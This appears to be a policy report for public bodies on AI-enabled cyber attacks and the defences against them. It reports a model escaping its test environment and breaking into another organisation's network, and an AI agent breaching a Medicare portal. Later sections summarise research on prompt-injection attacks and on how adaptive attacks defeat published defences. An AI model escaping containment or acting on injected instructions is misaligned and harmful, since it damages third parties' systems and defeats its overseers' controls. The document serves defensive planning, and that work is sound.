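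Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, completed 18 of the 32 steps for about £65, according to *Frontier AI Accelerates Cyber Attacks*. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives a slightly lower average of 16 steps and reports the first complete takeovers, by Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April. In May, the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported better results from a newer version of Mythos Preview.

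By then the institute needed a harder test, so it spent five months on Zero Energy, a network that imitates a company doing sensitive research. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped build it and the NCSC reviewed the design. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says the network has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way through.

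| Model | Network | Reported | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | April 2026 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | April 2026 | 3 of 10 runs |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | May 2026 | 3 of 10 runs |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | May 2026 | 6 of 10 runs |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | December 2026 | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | December 2026 | 11 of 11 finished runs |
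| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | December 2026 | 12 of 12 runs |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour the institute had not seen in its earlier tests.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the result's limits. Zero Energy had automatic security controls but no security team to detect and respond to the intruder. It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute intended, so they began roughly where an attacker would be after breaking in. The test is therefore strong evidence of what a model can do inside a network with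 no security team, but much weaker evidence of whether it could break in.

An incident in July 2026 suggests that these skills carry over to real networks. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) reports that a model found new flaws, escaped from its test environment and broke into another organisation's working network. Booz Allen sells cyber security services, so it has an interest in stressing the danger, but OpenAI's agent also broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal without help.

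The institute also tracks the length of task that models can complete, measured by how long a human expert would take. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate it would grow almost sixfold in a year:

2^(12 ÷ 4.7) ≈ 5.9

Mythos Preview then completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, so the tasks had become too easy to show whether progress was speeding up further.

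### Who can use the strongest models?

The institute switched off the safeguards that normally make a model refuse to help with hacking. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with those safeguards on, and offers a more permissive version only to security specialists it has approved. Most criminals therefore cannot simply buy what the institute tested.

Attackers can download open-weight models, whose parameters anyone may copy and modify. Developers cannot withdraw these models or monitor their use, and users can often remove the safeguards. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models matched leading closed models from four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

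The gap has since stayed about the same while both kinds of model improved. According to the AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a Chinese model that became available for download in November matched an Anthropic model from June on three simulated networks. If open models continue to trail by four to seven months, one could match GPT-6.2 Astra between March and June 2027. The institute does not promise the gap will stay the same, but public bodies can plan around those dates.

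Cost is a small obstacle for attackers. A full run on The Last Ones cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, the best open model in the July comparison. On RAND's scale, even the least capable attackers have up to $1,000, enough for about 20 runs with GLM-5.2. However, GLM-5.2 did not complete the attack, so the same budget will buy more once open models catch up.

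### AI-assisted attacks on governments

The attackers who compromised the European Commission in October 2026 apparently used Artex, a framework that lets AI agents carry out much of an intrusion (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex.

The evidence for two other cases is less direct. Booz Allen cites reports that suspected Chinese state hackers used autonomous AI against several government organisations in an Asian country in August 2026. It also notes that in late 2025 Anthropic reported the first large spying campaign carried out almost entirely by AI. Both reports concern states, which had skilled hackers before they had AI, so criminals' use of cheap tools may be the bigger change for most public bodies.

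In September and early November, NCSC officials warned of a rise in attacks that experts had not yet observed, but on 24 November the agency said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Many of the attackers use frameworks built for red teams, people hired to attack a system to find its weaknesses. They combine these frameworks with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones.

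According to Martin, the NCSC found that none of the weaknesses exploited in these attacks was new. The frameworks search exhaustively, learn from failed attempts and run continuously, so they can find a forgotten password or an unprotected connection in minutes. They also generate a lot of network activity, which makes them easy to detect. The agency warns that future tools may be harder to detect.

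### The PHP flaws

Defenders' use of AI can also put pressure on public bodies, because every flaw defenders find needs a patch. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) reports that the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, issued urgent fixes for two critical flaws on 21 October 2026. Security researchers had found the flaws in audits using OpenAI and Google models.

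News of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit them before website owners could install the fixes. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) says that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

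The decoys show that somebody had a working exploit within five days of the patch. The lack of mass attacks is encouraging, but it is unclear how much of it was due to quick patching, the temporary restrictions or attackers' lack of interest. A quiet intrusion that week might also have gone unnoticed.

A patch can help attackers, because they can compare the old and new versions of the software to work out what the flaw was. A public body is then in a race:

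days exposed = days to install the patch − days until attackers have an exploit

Suppose a council takes 14 days to install patches. If attackers need 30 days to write an exploit, the council is safe from it. If AI cuts that to three days, the council is exposed for 11 days, even though it patches as quickly as before. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the NCSC now wants IT teams to patch within hours.

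### Weaknesses in cryptography

AI can also find weaknesses in the mathematics that protects data. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found flaws in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) named no algorithms, and the companies withheld their methods. They had informed the US government before the announcement, and said the public faced no immediate threat.

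The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that Britain's NCSC considers the discovery new and valid, and that it concerns algorithms now in use. The agency saw no immediate threat. Bloomingbit, citing the Financial Times, reports that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a common standard in online finance.

The two companies say the weaknesses do not affect the newer American post-quantum standards. Cryptographers designed these standards to withstand quantum computers, which could one day break much of today's encryption. Many organisations had treated switching to them as a long project, but Anthropic and OpenAI have now moved their own switch forward to the first half of 2027. Three days before the announcement, the US National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch.

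Until someone identifies the vulnerable algorithm, a public body cannot patch it, but it can find out where it uses older cryptography and ask its suppliers when they will replace it. An adversary can copy encrypted files now and read them once a method becomes available, so health, intelligence and child protection records, which stay sensitive for decades, deserve priority.

### Do the basics still work?

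On 22 June 2026 the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, issued a joint warning titled *The AI shift in cyber risk*. It predicts that the most advanced AI models will transform both attack and defence, and adds, "The timeline is not years, it is months."

Despite their urgent tone, the agencies recommend familiar measures. They ask leaders to disconnect systems that don't need to be exposed, patch faster, deal with unsupported systems, tighten control over accounts and rehearse their response to a breach. The British government had given similar advice in an open letter to business leaders in April. According to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026), the letter recommended the same steps against AI-driven attacks as against traditional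 ones.

Good evidence supports this advice. The NCSC says that good basic security would prevent nearly everything it has seen from attackers with AI frameworks. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) also reports that several companies' models reached real systems during security tests in summer 2026, and that most got in by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. Even an attacker with a very capable model has no reason to look for a zero-day if a stolen password works.

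Zero Energy is the main counterevidence. Two models took over its network even though its designers had followed many standard defensive practices. The NCSC's finding describes what attackers were doing in November, mostly with cheaper models, while Zero Energy shows what they may be able to do in 2027. Patching also cannot stop a zero-day, but a public body can still limit the damage by keeping systems off the internet and separating them from each other. It also needs people to watch for intruders, who are easier to detect while their tools are noisy. Zero Energy had no one doing this.

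### Who gains more, attackers or defenders?

Defenders have the same models, and often get them first. They can also use the source code of their own systems to look for flaws, and have permission to test them. RUSI says Mythos Preview reportedly helped to find 271 flaws in the Firefox browser, though nobody disclosed how serious they were. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) quotes the head of the NCSC as saying that the developers of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month.

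Public bodies can also use AI to find weaknesses in their own systems. The AI Security Institute spent two weeks using several models to search a test version of its cloud platform for faulty settings, and found and fixed several real problems. Its staff know AI unusually well, so a small council should not expect equally quick results.

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders for now. He starts from security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that all offensive problems are technical. An attacker can use an AI agent against a target and accept that it will sometimes break things, but a benefits agency cannot take that risk by letting an agent rewrite its payment system, because a mistake could stop people's payments. Chismon does not think autonomous defences are mature enough to rely on.

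The head start defenders hoped for has also been short. A month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 was nearly as good at finding and exploiting flaws.

Defenders can point to thousands of repaired flaws, and those who expect attackers to gain can point to a growing number of intrusions through old weaknesses. Both can be true because the evidence mostly concerns different stages, and a repair protects a public body only after somebody installs it. AI may therefore make large software companies safer while leaving many of their customers more exposed. The outlook is worst for systems that suppliers no longer support, since AI can find new flaws in them and nobody will issue a patch.

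### What this means for planning

AI can make attackers more dangerous to a public body even if they have no interest in its AI systems and their intent has not changed. A threat assessment that rates a criminal group's capability as low because its members have little skill may need revising if they can now hire or download the skill they lack. Assessments also need more frequent review. Open models trail the leading ones by four to seven months, so an annual assessment could be out of date well before the next one.

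When AI makes attacks cheaper, small organisations lose some of the protection they had from being unattractive targets, even if each attempt is no more likely to succeed. Suppose a criminal has $20,000, and one council in 50 has a weakness the criminal can use. If each attempt takes $5,000 of a skilled person's time, the criminal can try four councils and will probably find nothing. At $168 an attempt, the criminal can try 119 councils and would find two or three with a usable weakness on average. Only the $168 figure comes from a real test, and attacks from outside a network may cost more.

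A public body that has never bought an AI system still has to plan for attackers who use one. The old systems most at risk are often ones nobody has considered in connection with AI. A manager who asks how AI changes the organisation's risks may look only at the new chatbot and miss a 15-year-old licensing database that is still reachable from the internet. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations with longstanding weaknesses that AI can uncover.

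## What should every public body do first?

Baseline measures are the defences that every public body needs against stolen passwords, unpatched software, ransomware and its own mistakes, even if it expects no skilled attack on its AI. Most of these measures predate chatbots. After OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare statistics portal, the Australian prime minister's department examined how ready the government was for such incidents. Its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* concludes that the existing fundamentals of cyber security remain essential.

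The table below lists eight baseline measures in the order a public body would normally start them. The inventory comes first because staff cannot patch or back up a system they have forgotten. A body with little money may have to spend it in a different order.

| Measure | Conventional attack it stops or limits | AI-specific attack it also hinders | AI-specific attack it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
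| Inventory of systems | Break-ins through forgotten servers, once staff have found and secured them | Prompt injection through an assistant that nobody knew was reading outsiders' text | Any attack on a system that stays as it was |
| Control of identities and accounts | Logins with stolen passwords | Poisoning or tampering through a stolen staff account | Prompt injection and evasion by ordinary users |
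| Patching | Exploits for known software flaws | Particular injection routes that a supplier has closed, such as EchoLeak | Prompt injection in general, evasion, poisoning |
| Separation of networks | Ransomware or an intruder spreading from one computer to the rest | Theft of internal files through a public chatbot | False answers from the chatbot itself |
| Tested backups | Ransomware and deletion of data | Poisoning and tampering, if a clean copy survives | Extraction of a model or its training data |
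| Logging | Long intrusions that staff would otherwise miss | Extraction and repeated jailbreaks, which take many queries | A single injection that looks like normal use |
| Supplier terms | Break-ins through a supplier's poor security | Tampering with a model before delivery | A backdoor that the supplier has not noticed |
| Limits on data and actions | Misuse of an agent's stolen account | Prompt injection, by reducing the damage | Evasion or poisoning that changes a decision the system may make |

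### Finding every system, including unapproved AI tools

NCSC-IE's *Securing AI Adoption in the Public Sector*, a companion to its risk assessment, asks public bodies to keep an AI inventory that lists their datasets, models, prompts, software versions and connectors, with an owner for each. Connectors, which link an AI system to other systems, deserve particular attention because they show what an intruder could reach through the AI.

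Some AI tools never pass through a purchasing department. An employee may paste a document into a free chatbot, or a supplier may add an assistant to software that the body already uses. NCSC-IE calls staff use of unapproved tools "shadow AI". Shadow AI can do harm even without an attacker. For example, a caseworker who pastes a medical report into a personal chatbot account discloses it to an outside company, on terms the public body never agreed to.

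Banning unapproved AI tools may not be enough alone, because staff may just use them on personal phones, where the public body cannot see it. NCSC-IE's guide suggests giving staff an approved tool, then monitoring the body's systems to see whether they switch to it. If they don't, the approved tool probably lacks something they need, and the staff who still use other tools can explain what.

### Accounts, patches and networks

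Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity, such as a physical key, as well as a password. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), from GAO, the US Congress's auditor, describes an attack in February 2026 in which several commercial AI services allowed a person with little skill to attack many targets. The attacker used passwords stolen in earlier incidents to get into devices that had weak passwords and no multi-factor authentication. A second check at login would probably have kept the attacker out.

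Each AI agent needs its own account, so that the public body can switch off one agent without stopping the others and can tell from the logs which agent changed a record. An agent that uses an employee's account has all of that employee's permissions.

Patching depends on somebody telling the right person about a flaw. A central British service scans thousands of public sector organisations for about a thousand kinds of weakness visible from the internet, and notifies whoever is responsible. Poireault (2026), in *UK Government Shifts to Service-Led Cyber Governance After Audit*, reports that this cut the median time to fix weaknesses in organisations' internet domains from about 50 days to eight. Half of the fixes still take longer than eight days, and attackers had a working exploit for the PHP flaws within five days.

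Patches can also change how an AI system behaves. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, advises developers to treat a major update as a new version and repeat the security tests. A body that rents a model should therefore find out in advance when the supplier will replace it.

Some old systems cannot be patched, so a public body has to isolate or replace them. PM&C's review recommends reducing outdated technology and keeping systems off the internet where possible. If an intruder breaks into a system that has to stay online, separating networks limits how far they can get.

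NCSC-IE applies the same principle to an imaginary department that builds one assistant for the public and another for its caseworkers. The department puts the public website in a separate zone, so that somebody who breaks into it cannot reach the internal system. It also gives the public assistant only documents cleared for publication. Only the second step helps against prompt injection, because a network barrier lets ordinary questions through, whereas the assistant cannot reveal a document it cannot read, whatever it is asked.

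### Backups, logs and suppliers

The Rhysida ransomware gang attacked the British Library in October 2023, stealing some of its data and encrypting or destroying more. A year later the library was still rebuilding its research services. Backups shorten this kind of recovery only if the attacker can't reach them and staff have practised restoring from them.

To recover an AI system, the body needs old copies of the model's settings and instructions, its documents and any training data the body holds. Poisoning makes recovery harder because it may go unnoticed for months. If a clerk starts falsifying fraud outcomes in March and nobody notices until September, a body that keeps backups for three months has no clean copy left.

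Recovery plans also help when systems fail without an attack. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted thousands of British services. DSIT's *Government Cyber Action Plan* (2026) puts the cost to the British economy at between £1.7 billion and £2.3 billion.

Logs record what users and systems did. ETSI's standard requires organisations to keep them but only recommends analysing them. Unread logs can still help investigators reconstruct an attack afterwards, but they will not help anyone interrupt one. For an AI assistant, useful records include the prompt, the answer, the user and any files the user uploaded. Logs for an AI agent also need to show which tools the agent used.

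A public body depends on its suppliers' security as well as its own. In June 2024, an attack on a company that processed blood tests for hospitals in south-east London led two NHS trusts to postpone 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures. A public body can use its contracts to require suppliers to maintain basic security and report attacks promptly. It can also plan how to work without a supplier, since a contract cannot prevent an attack.

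For AI contracts, NCSC-IE also asks whether the supplier will train models on the body's data, where it stores that data, and which company provides the underlying model. The last question matters because a small firm that sells chatbots may depend entirely on a large AI company that the public body has no contract with. A council is unlikely to get a large supplier to rewrite its terms, but it can compare products before it buys and check the privacy settings itself.

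### Limits on what an AI system can reach

ETSI's standard requires organisations to give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, and to assess the risk of each permission. Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, commissioned by the British government, gives the example of a council whose chatbot advises people on planning applications and handles them. To give advice, the chatbot only needs to read published policies. To handle an application, it needs to open a case and attach the applicant's documents. It doesn't need to read other people's applications, delete cases or grant planning permission, so the council should withhold those permissions.

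Every public body with an AI system that can read private data or take actions needs limits on what that system can do. These limits protect against more than attacks on AI. An agent may send a wrong payment because a thief has stolen its account, because a letter contained hidden instructions, or because the model misread a form. A limit in the payment system works in all three cases, and the body does not have to predict which will happen.

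The benefit from errors alone can be large. Suppose an agent handles 20,000 refund requests a year and gets 0.5% of them wrong. The most it could lose through these errors is:

largest loss = requests × error rate × limit on each payment

If the agent can pay refunds of up to £5,000 without approval, its 100 mistakes a year could cost as much as £500,000. If the limit is £200 and staff decide anything larger, the agent's own mistakes could cost at most £20,000 a year. Real losses would usually be smaller, since most wrong refunds would be below the limit.

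An attacker with a reliable trick would not be restricted to 0.5% of requests, so the agent also needs a limit on its total payments. A daily limit of £10,000 would stop the agent after at most 50 payments of £200, and an employee could then find out why it had paid so much.

Ordinary software outside the model has to enforce these limits. A model instructed not to make payments above £200 may still attempt one, but a payment system that rejects larger amounts will block it regardless of the model's input.

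Unused functions also create risk. ETSI's standard gives the example of a model that can handle several types of input in a service that needs only one. If a council's chatbot only answers typed questions, switching off image uploads removes a place where attackers could hide instructions, without removing anything its users need.

Tighter limits make an agent less useful and can overload the people who approve its actions. An employee who has to approve 300 routine requests a day may stop reading them. A public body can reduce the load by letting the agent take small, reversible actions without approval and requiring approval for those that are expensive or hard to undo. If an organisation relies on human oversight to control a risk, ETSI's standard requires it to verify that the technical measures that support that oversight work. A simple check is to insert some obviously wrong requests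 and count how many the staff reject.

Limiting a system's permissions does not help when the harmful decision is one the system must be able to make. For example, a fraud model has to score claims, so permissions cannot stop it from giving a false claim a low fraud score. A public body that expects someone to exploit this needs additional measures.

### The Irish guidelines and the European standard

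ETSI, a European standards organisation, published its standard, EN 304 223, in December 2025. The standard is based on a voluntary British code of practice. Its 13 principles contain detailed provisions, which use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. NCSC-IE turned the standard into seven principles for Irish public bodies, including small ones without AI specialists. Both documents cover a system from design to retirement.

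| Phase | NCSC-IE's principles | ETSI's principles |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 1. Informed design and awareness of risk | 1. Staff awareness; 2. Design for security; 3. Assessment of threats; 4. Human responsibility |
| Development | 2. Record and protect all assets; 3. Security controls and supply chain | 5. Assets; 6. Infrastructure; 7. Supply chain; 8. Documentation; 9. Testing |
| Deployment | 4. Testing and validation; 5. Oversight and transparency | 10. Communication with users |
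| Maintenance | 6. Continuous oversight and rapid response | 11. Updates and patches; 12. Monitoring |
| End of life | 7. Safe disposal, with records | 13. Disposal of data and models |

The Irish guide is mostly a list of questions, such as whether staff have tested a way to switch the system off. A manager with no technical training can ask a supplier or an IT team these questions. The questions are harder to audit against than ETSI's provisions, because two bodies could both answer "yes" with very different arrangements.

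The Irish guide repeatedly deals with unapproved AI tools, which ETSI's standard does not mention. ETSI's standard is more explicit about what an AI system may do in other systems. The Irish guide's questions cover which data should be out of bounds and where staff can intervene, but a body that plans to use agents should add ETSI's rule on permissions.

### A department's office assistant

NCSC-IE works through the example of a department with about 500 staff that wants an AI assistant for drafting and analysis. Staff open it in a browser and choose what to type or upload. The assistant cannot read their mailboxes, calendars or other files. The department takes these steps:

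1. It decides what staff may submit. They may use public information and non-sensitive drafts, but not case files, personal data or classified material.
2. It checks the supplier's security certificates, where the supplier stores data, and whether it will use the department's documents to train models.
3. It requires multi-factor authentication and, where the product allows, blocks uploads of sensitive types of file.
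4. It trains staff before giving them access. They learn to check the assistant's answers and that a document from outside may contain hidden instructions.
5. A small group tries the assistant for four weeks before everyone else gets it.
6. Every month the security team reviews the logs, looks for unapproved AI tools and confirms that an update has not switched training on the department's data back on.
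7. When the department stops using the assistant, it removes the accounts and gets the supplier to confirm that it has deleted the stored prompts and answers.

The assistant's limited access gives the department much of its protection. The assistant is not connected to employees' mailboxes, so an email like the one in EchoLeak could not make it search them. Hidden instructions in an uploaded document could still distort a summary and might expose other material in the same conversation.

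One of the department's safeguards is a rule that staff should upload only documents whose full contents they have inspected, including hidden text and tracked changes. Most staff would not know how to find hidden text, and if each of the 500 employees uploaded two documents a week, they would have to inspect 1,000 documents a week in total. The rule may make people more careful with files from strangers, but the department should assume that some malicious documents will get through.

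The ban on case files keeps sensitive data away from the supplier, but caseworkers who want help with those files may turn to an unapproved tool. The monthly search should reveal some of this use. The department could then approve a more tightly controlled assistant for casework, which would need a new risk assessment because it would handle personal data.

### How far governments are from this baseline

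The most detailed figures come from Britain. Between April 2023 and July 2024, 35 departments and other central bodies assessed 72 IT systems they considered critical, and independent reviewers checked 58 of them. The National Audit Office's *Government cyber resilience* (2025) reports that several basic controls were at low levels of maturity, including asset management, monitoring and incident planning. Some of the government's most important systems therefore lacked a dependable version of the first measure in the table above.

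The reviews left out legacy systems, which are outdated but still in use, because many of the recommended controls would not work on them. Departments separately reported at least 228 legacy systems in March 2024. They rated 63 of these red, meaning that serious problems were likely and damaging. They had no fully funded plan to fix 120 of the 228.

Later findings are similar. Parliament published the Public Accounts Committee's *Government cyber resilience* in May 2025. The committee noted that resilience was "substantially lower" than the Cabinet Office had expected, according to Civil Service World's *Departments have underestimated threat posed by cyberattacks, MPs warn*. By January 2025, 28 organisations had identified 319 legacy systems, about a quarter of them rated red. That would be around 80 red-rated systems, up from 63, but the increase may be due to fuller reporting. Both counts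 are self-reported.

In its January 2026 plan, DSIT called the cyber risk to the public sector "critically high" and admitted that the government would miss its target of making every government organisation able to withstand known methods of attack by 2030. DSIT estimated that 28% of government technology was legacy. Five months later, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) found that outdated and insecure systems were still common across the public sector. The same month, the Public Accounts Committee warned that national museums and galleries had not learned from earlier attacks and remained highly vulnerable (Scroxton, 2026, *UK's cultural institutions failing on cyber security, warns PAC*).

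Breandán Knowlton-Hung, a senior government security official, said in September 2026 that departments' scores were improving every year, but too slowly for the threat. *Government slammed for 'complacent' cyber resilience stance* (Kelly, 2026) reports that a House of Lords committee criticised the government's stance on cyber resilience that autumn.

The government had set minimum standards for years, so a lack of guidance does not explain these results. Knowlton-Hung said people had been unable to act rather than unwilling. The National Audit Office found that one in three cyber security roles in central government was vacant or filled by a temporary worker in 2023–24. Seventy per cent of specialist security architects were temporary. Some departments had also cut back their security programmes to pay for other priorities.

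The evidence from the United States and Australia is less precise. GAO says the US government is still not keeping pace with cyber threats, and lists better use of fundamental practices among 16 options for policymakers. Its 2026 report is a study of technology, though, and does not score individual agencies. Australian ministers ordered an urgent review of outdated systems in response to the Medicare breach, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026). Information Age's *Govt agencies taking three months to report data breaches* (2026) suggests agencies are also slow to disclose breaches. Neither report shows what share of Australian systems meets the baseline.

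The British reviews covered central government, so they do not show how well councils are doing. A council can find out with less work than a large department, because it has fewer systems to list. It could start by asking who owns each system, when somebody last patched it and when somebody last restored it from a backup.

### What the law requires

Most guidance on AI security is not legally binding. NCSC-IE describes its guidelines as advisory, and the British code behind ETSI's standard is voluntary. But the law requires some public bodies to meet much of the baseline, usually through legislation that also applies to conventional systems. For example, data protection law in the EU and Britain requires organisations to keep personal data appropriately secure, whether or not they use AI.

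**European Union.** NIS2, the EU's main cyber security directive, covers central government, and member states can extend it to local authorities. The bodies it covers must report significant incidents and manage their risks through measures including access control, backups and supply-chain security. The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, such as those that assess eligibility for benefits, but the main duties do not apply until December 2027 or August 2028. ETSI points out that an organisation that changes an AI system can count as its provider under the Act. A public body that adapts a model may therefore have heavier duties than one that uses it as supplied.

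**United Kingdom.** According to RUSI's *UK government admits years of cyber policy have failed, announces reset* (2026), the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill left most of the public sector outside its scope in January 2026. In its plan, DSIT promises to hold public bodies to equivalent standards, but this is government policy, which ministers can change more easily than a statute.

**United States.** The Federal Information Security Modernization Act requires federal agencies to run security programmes and have them independently evaluated every year. It does not generally apply to state and local governments, which have their own rules.

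The review by Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet asked the government to consider making AI companies report safety incidents within a fixed time. Ministers accepted this recommendation in November 2026, but their decision did not create a reporting duty, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). An Australian agency may still depend on a company choosing to tell it that an AI agent has broken into its systems.

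Public bodies can make some of the advice binding on suppliers by writing it into contracts. A council that buys a chatbot could require the supplier to meet specific provisions of EN 304 223, such as those on permissions and security testing. The council should copy the standard's number from the standard itself, because the appendix to the Irish guide misprints it as EN 104 223.

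## What more is needed against an adversary able and willing to attack AI?

Baseline measures limit the harm from a manipulated model, but they don't prevent the manipulation or stop a fraud model from giving a false claim a low risk score. Additional measures are meant to address these problems. Each one costs money, takes staff time or makes the AI less useful, so they are worth having only where a capable adversary is likely to attack the AI itself. A council whose chatbot answers questions about bin collections has little need for them, but a benefits agency whose language model reads claimants' documents may need several.

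The inventors of these measures often report that the measures stop nearly every attack. The value of these results depends on how hard the attackers tried.

### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

The simplest way to test a defence is to run a fixed list of known attacks against it. In an adaptive test, the attackers see what fails and try something else, as a determined criminal would.

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, describes a January 2025 test in which attacks written for a specific model succeeded far more often than standard ones. CAISI staff gave simulated office tasks to an agent that ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and hid malicious instructions in the material the agent had to read. The strongest standard attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute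 then wrote new attacks for this model, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in simulated banking, travel and messaging tasks, which they had not been written for.

Repeating an attack also made it more likely to succeed, because a model's response to the same text varies by chance. Across five harmful tasks, single attempts succeeded 57% of the time on average. When the testers tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose to 80%.

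*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) reports adaptive attacks on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defences' inventors had reported attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks, which came from automated search, specially trained attack models and a competition with more than 500 people, succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. One defence repeats the user's request after the untrusted document to keep the model focused on that request. Standard attacks succeeded against it as little as 1% of the time, and adaptive attacks more than 95%. One successful attack presented the malicious step as a security check that the agent had to complete before it could carry out the user's request, so repeating the request did not help.

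Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power, and some of their methods needed access to the model's parameters. Their results therefore describe the worst case. Tests from 2026 cover newer defences and, in some cases, attackers with far fewer resources.

### Designs that keep untrusted text away from powerful tools

An agent's ordinary permissions are the same for every task. A stricter design sets new limits for each task, before the model reads anything from outside. If an official asks an agent to summarise a taxpayer's letter, the system works out from the request that the agent only needs to read a file. Software outside the model then blocks the payment tool until the task is over, whatever the letter says.

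A related design tracks where each piece of information came from. It might let an agent pay a refund to an account number the official typed, but block a payment to one that appeared only in the letter.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against a language model acting as the attacker. The attacker could see only whether an attack had worked, and had six rounds to improve it. The table gives four of the results for agents running on GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old OpenAI model.

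| Defence | How it works | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Filters the text the agent reads | 0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | Filters the text the agent reads | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI | Filters the text the agent reads | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT | Restricts the agent to actions that fit the user's request | 2.6% | 6.4% |

The adaptive attacks succeeded 52.4% of the time with no defence and 7.7% of the time against Progent, which also sets permissions for each task. CaMeL, which tracks the flow of information, was the most effective defence overall, but it reduced usefulness the most on four of the five models.

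That loss varies widely. DRIFT reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the GPT-4o-mini agent completed by 18 percentage points, whereas Progent reduced it by at most seven. Progent's losses were much larger in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) than in *AutoDojo*. It cut the share of completed tasks from 47.5% to 20.8% in a messaging application and from 56.3% to 28.5% in an office one, and needed about 15 times as many calls to the model. Only 2.6% of attacks succeeded, but the researchers wrote their adaptive attack by hand and did not search for better ones. They also used a weaker, open model, which may explain some of the lost usefulness. A public body should measure the loss on its own tasks before it commits to a design.

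The loss is likely to be greatest in work that public bodies would most like to delegate. Ma and colleagues sorted tasks by how much the user left open. A request to change an address to a stated one leaves nothing open, while a request to do everything on a to-do list means the actions depend on an outside document. With PIGuard in place, attacks succeeded on 17.3% of the fully specified tasks and 54.2% of those that left the action open. DRIFT and Progent kept attacks at or below 11% on every kind of task, partly because they often limited the agent to reading tools when the user had named no action. Those limits make an agent safer, but they also prevent it from acting on incoming post. A benefits agency could avoid this problem by having staff choose from a short list of actions, such as "record a new address", instead of telling the agent to follow any instructions in a letter.

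### Input and output filters

An input filter is usually a small model that scans text for hidden instructions before the main model reads it. A public body can add one to an existing product without redesigning it. But agents completed a quarter to a half fewer ordinary tasks with the filters PIGuard and ProtectAI, because the filters also removed harmless text that the agents needed.

Legitimate letters to public bodies often contain instructions, and some, such as a claimant's "Please disregard my previous application", closely resemble a classic prompt injection. A skilled attacker can also disguise an instruction as ordinary data, such as one more entry in a list of tasks.

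Filters are still worthwhile against people who copy attacks from the internet, since PIGuard blocked every fixed attack in *AutoDojo*. An agency that uses a filter should send the documents it flags to an employee, so that honest claimants don't lose a claim because of their wording.

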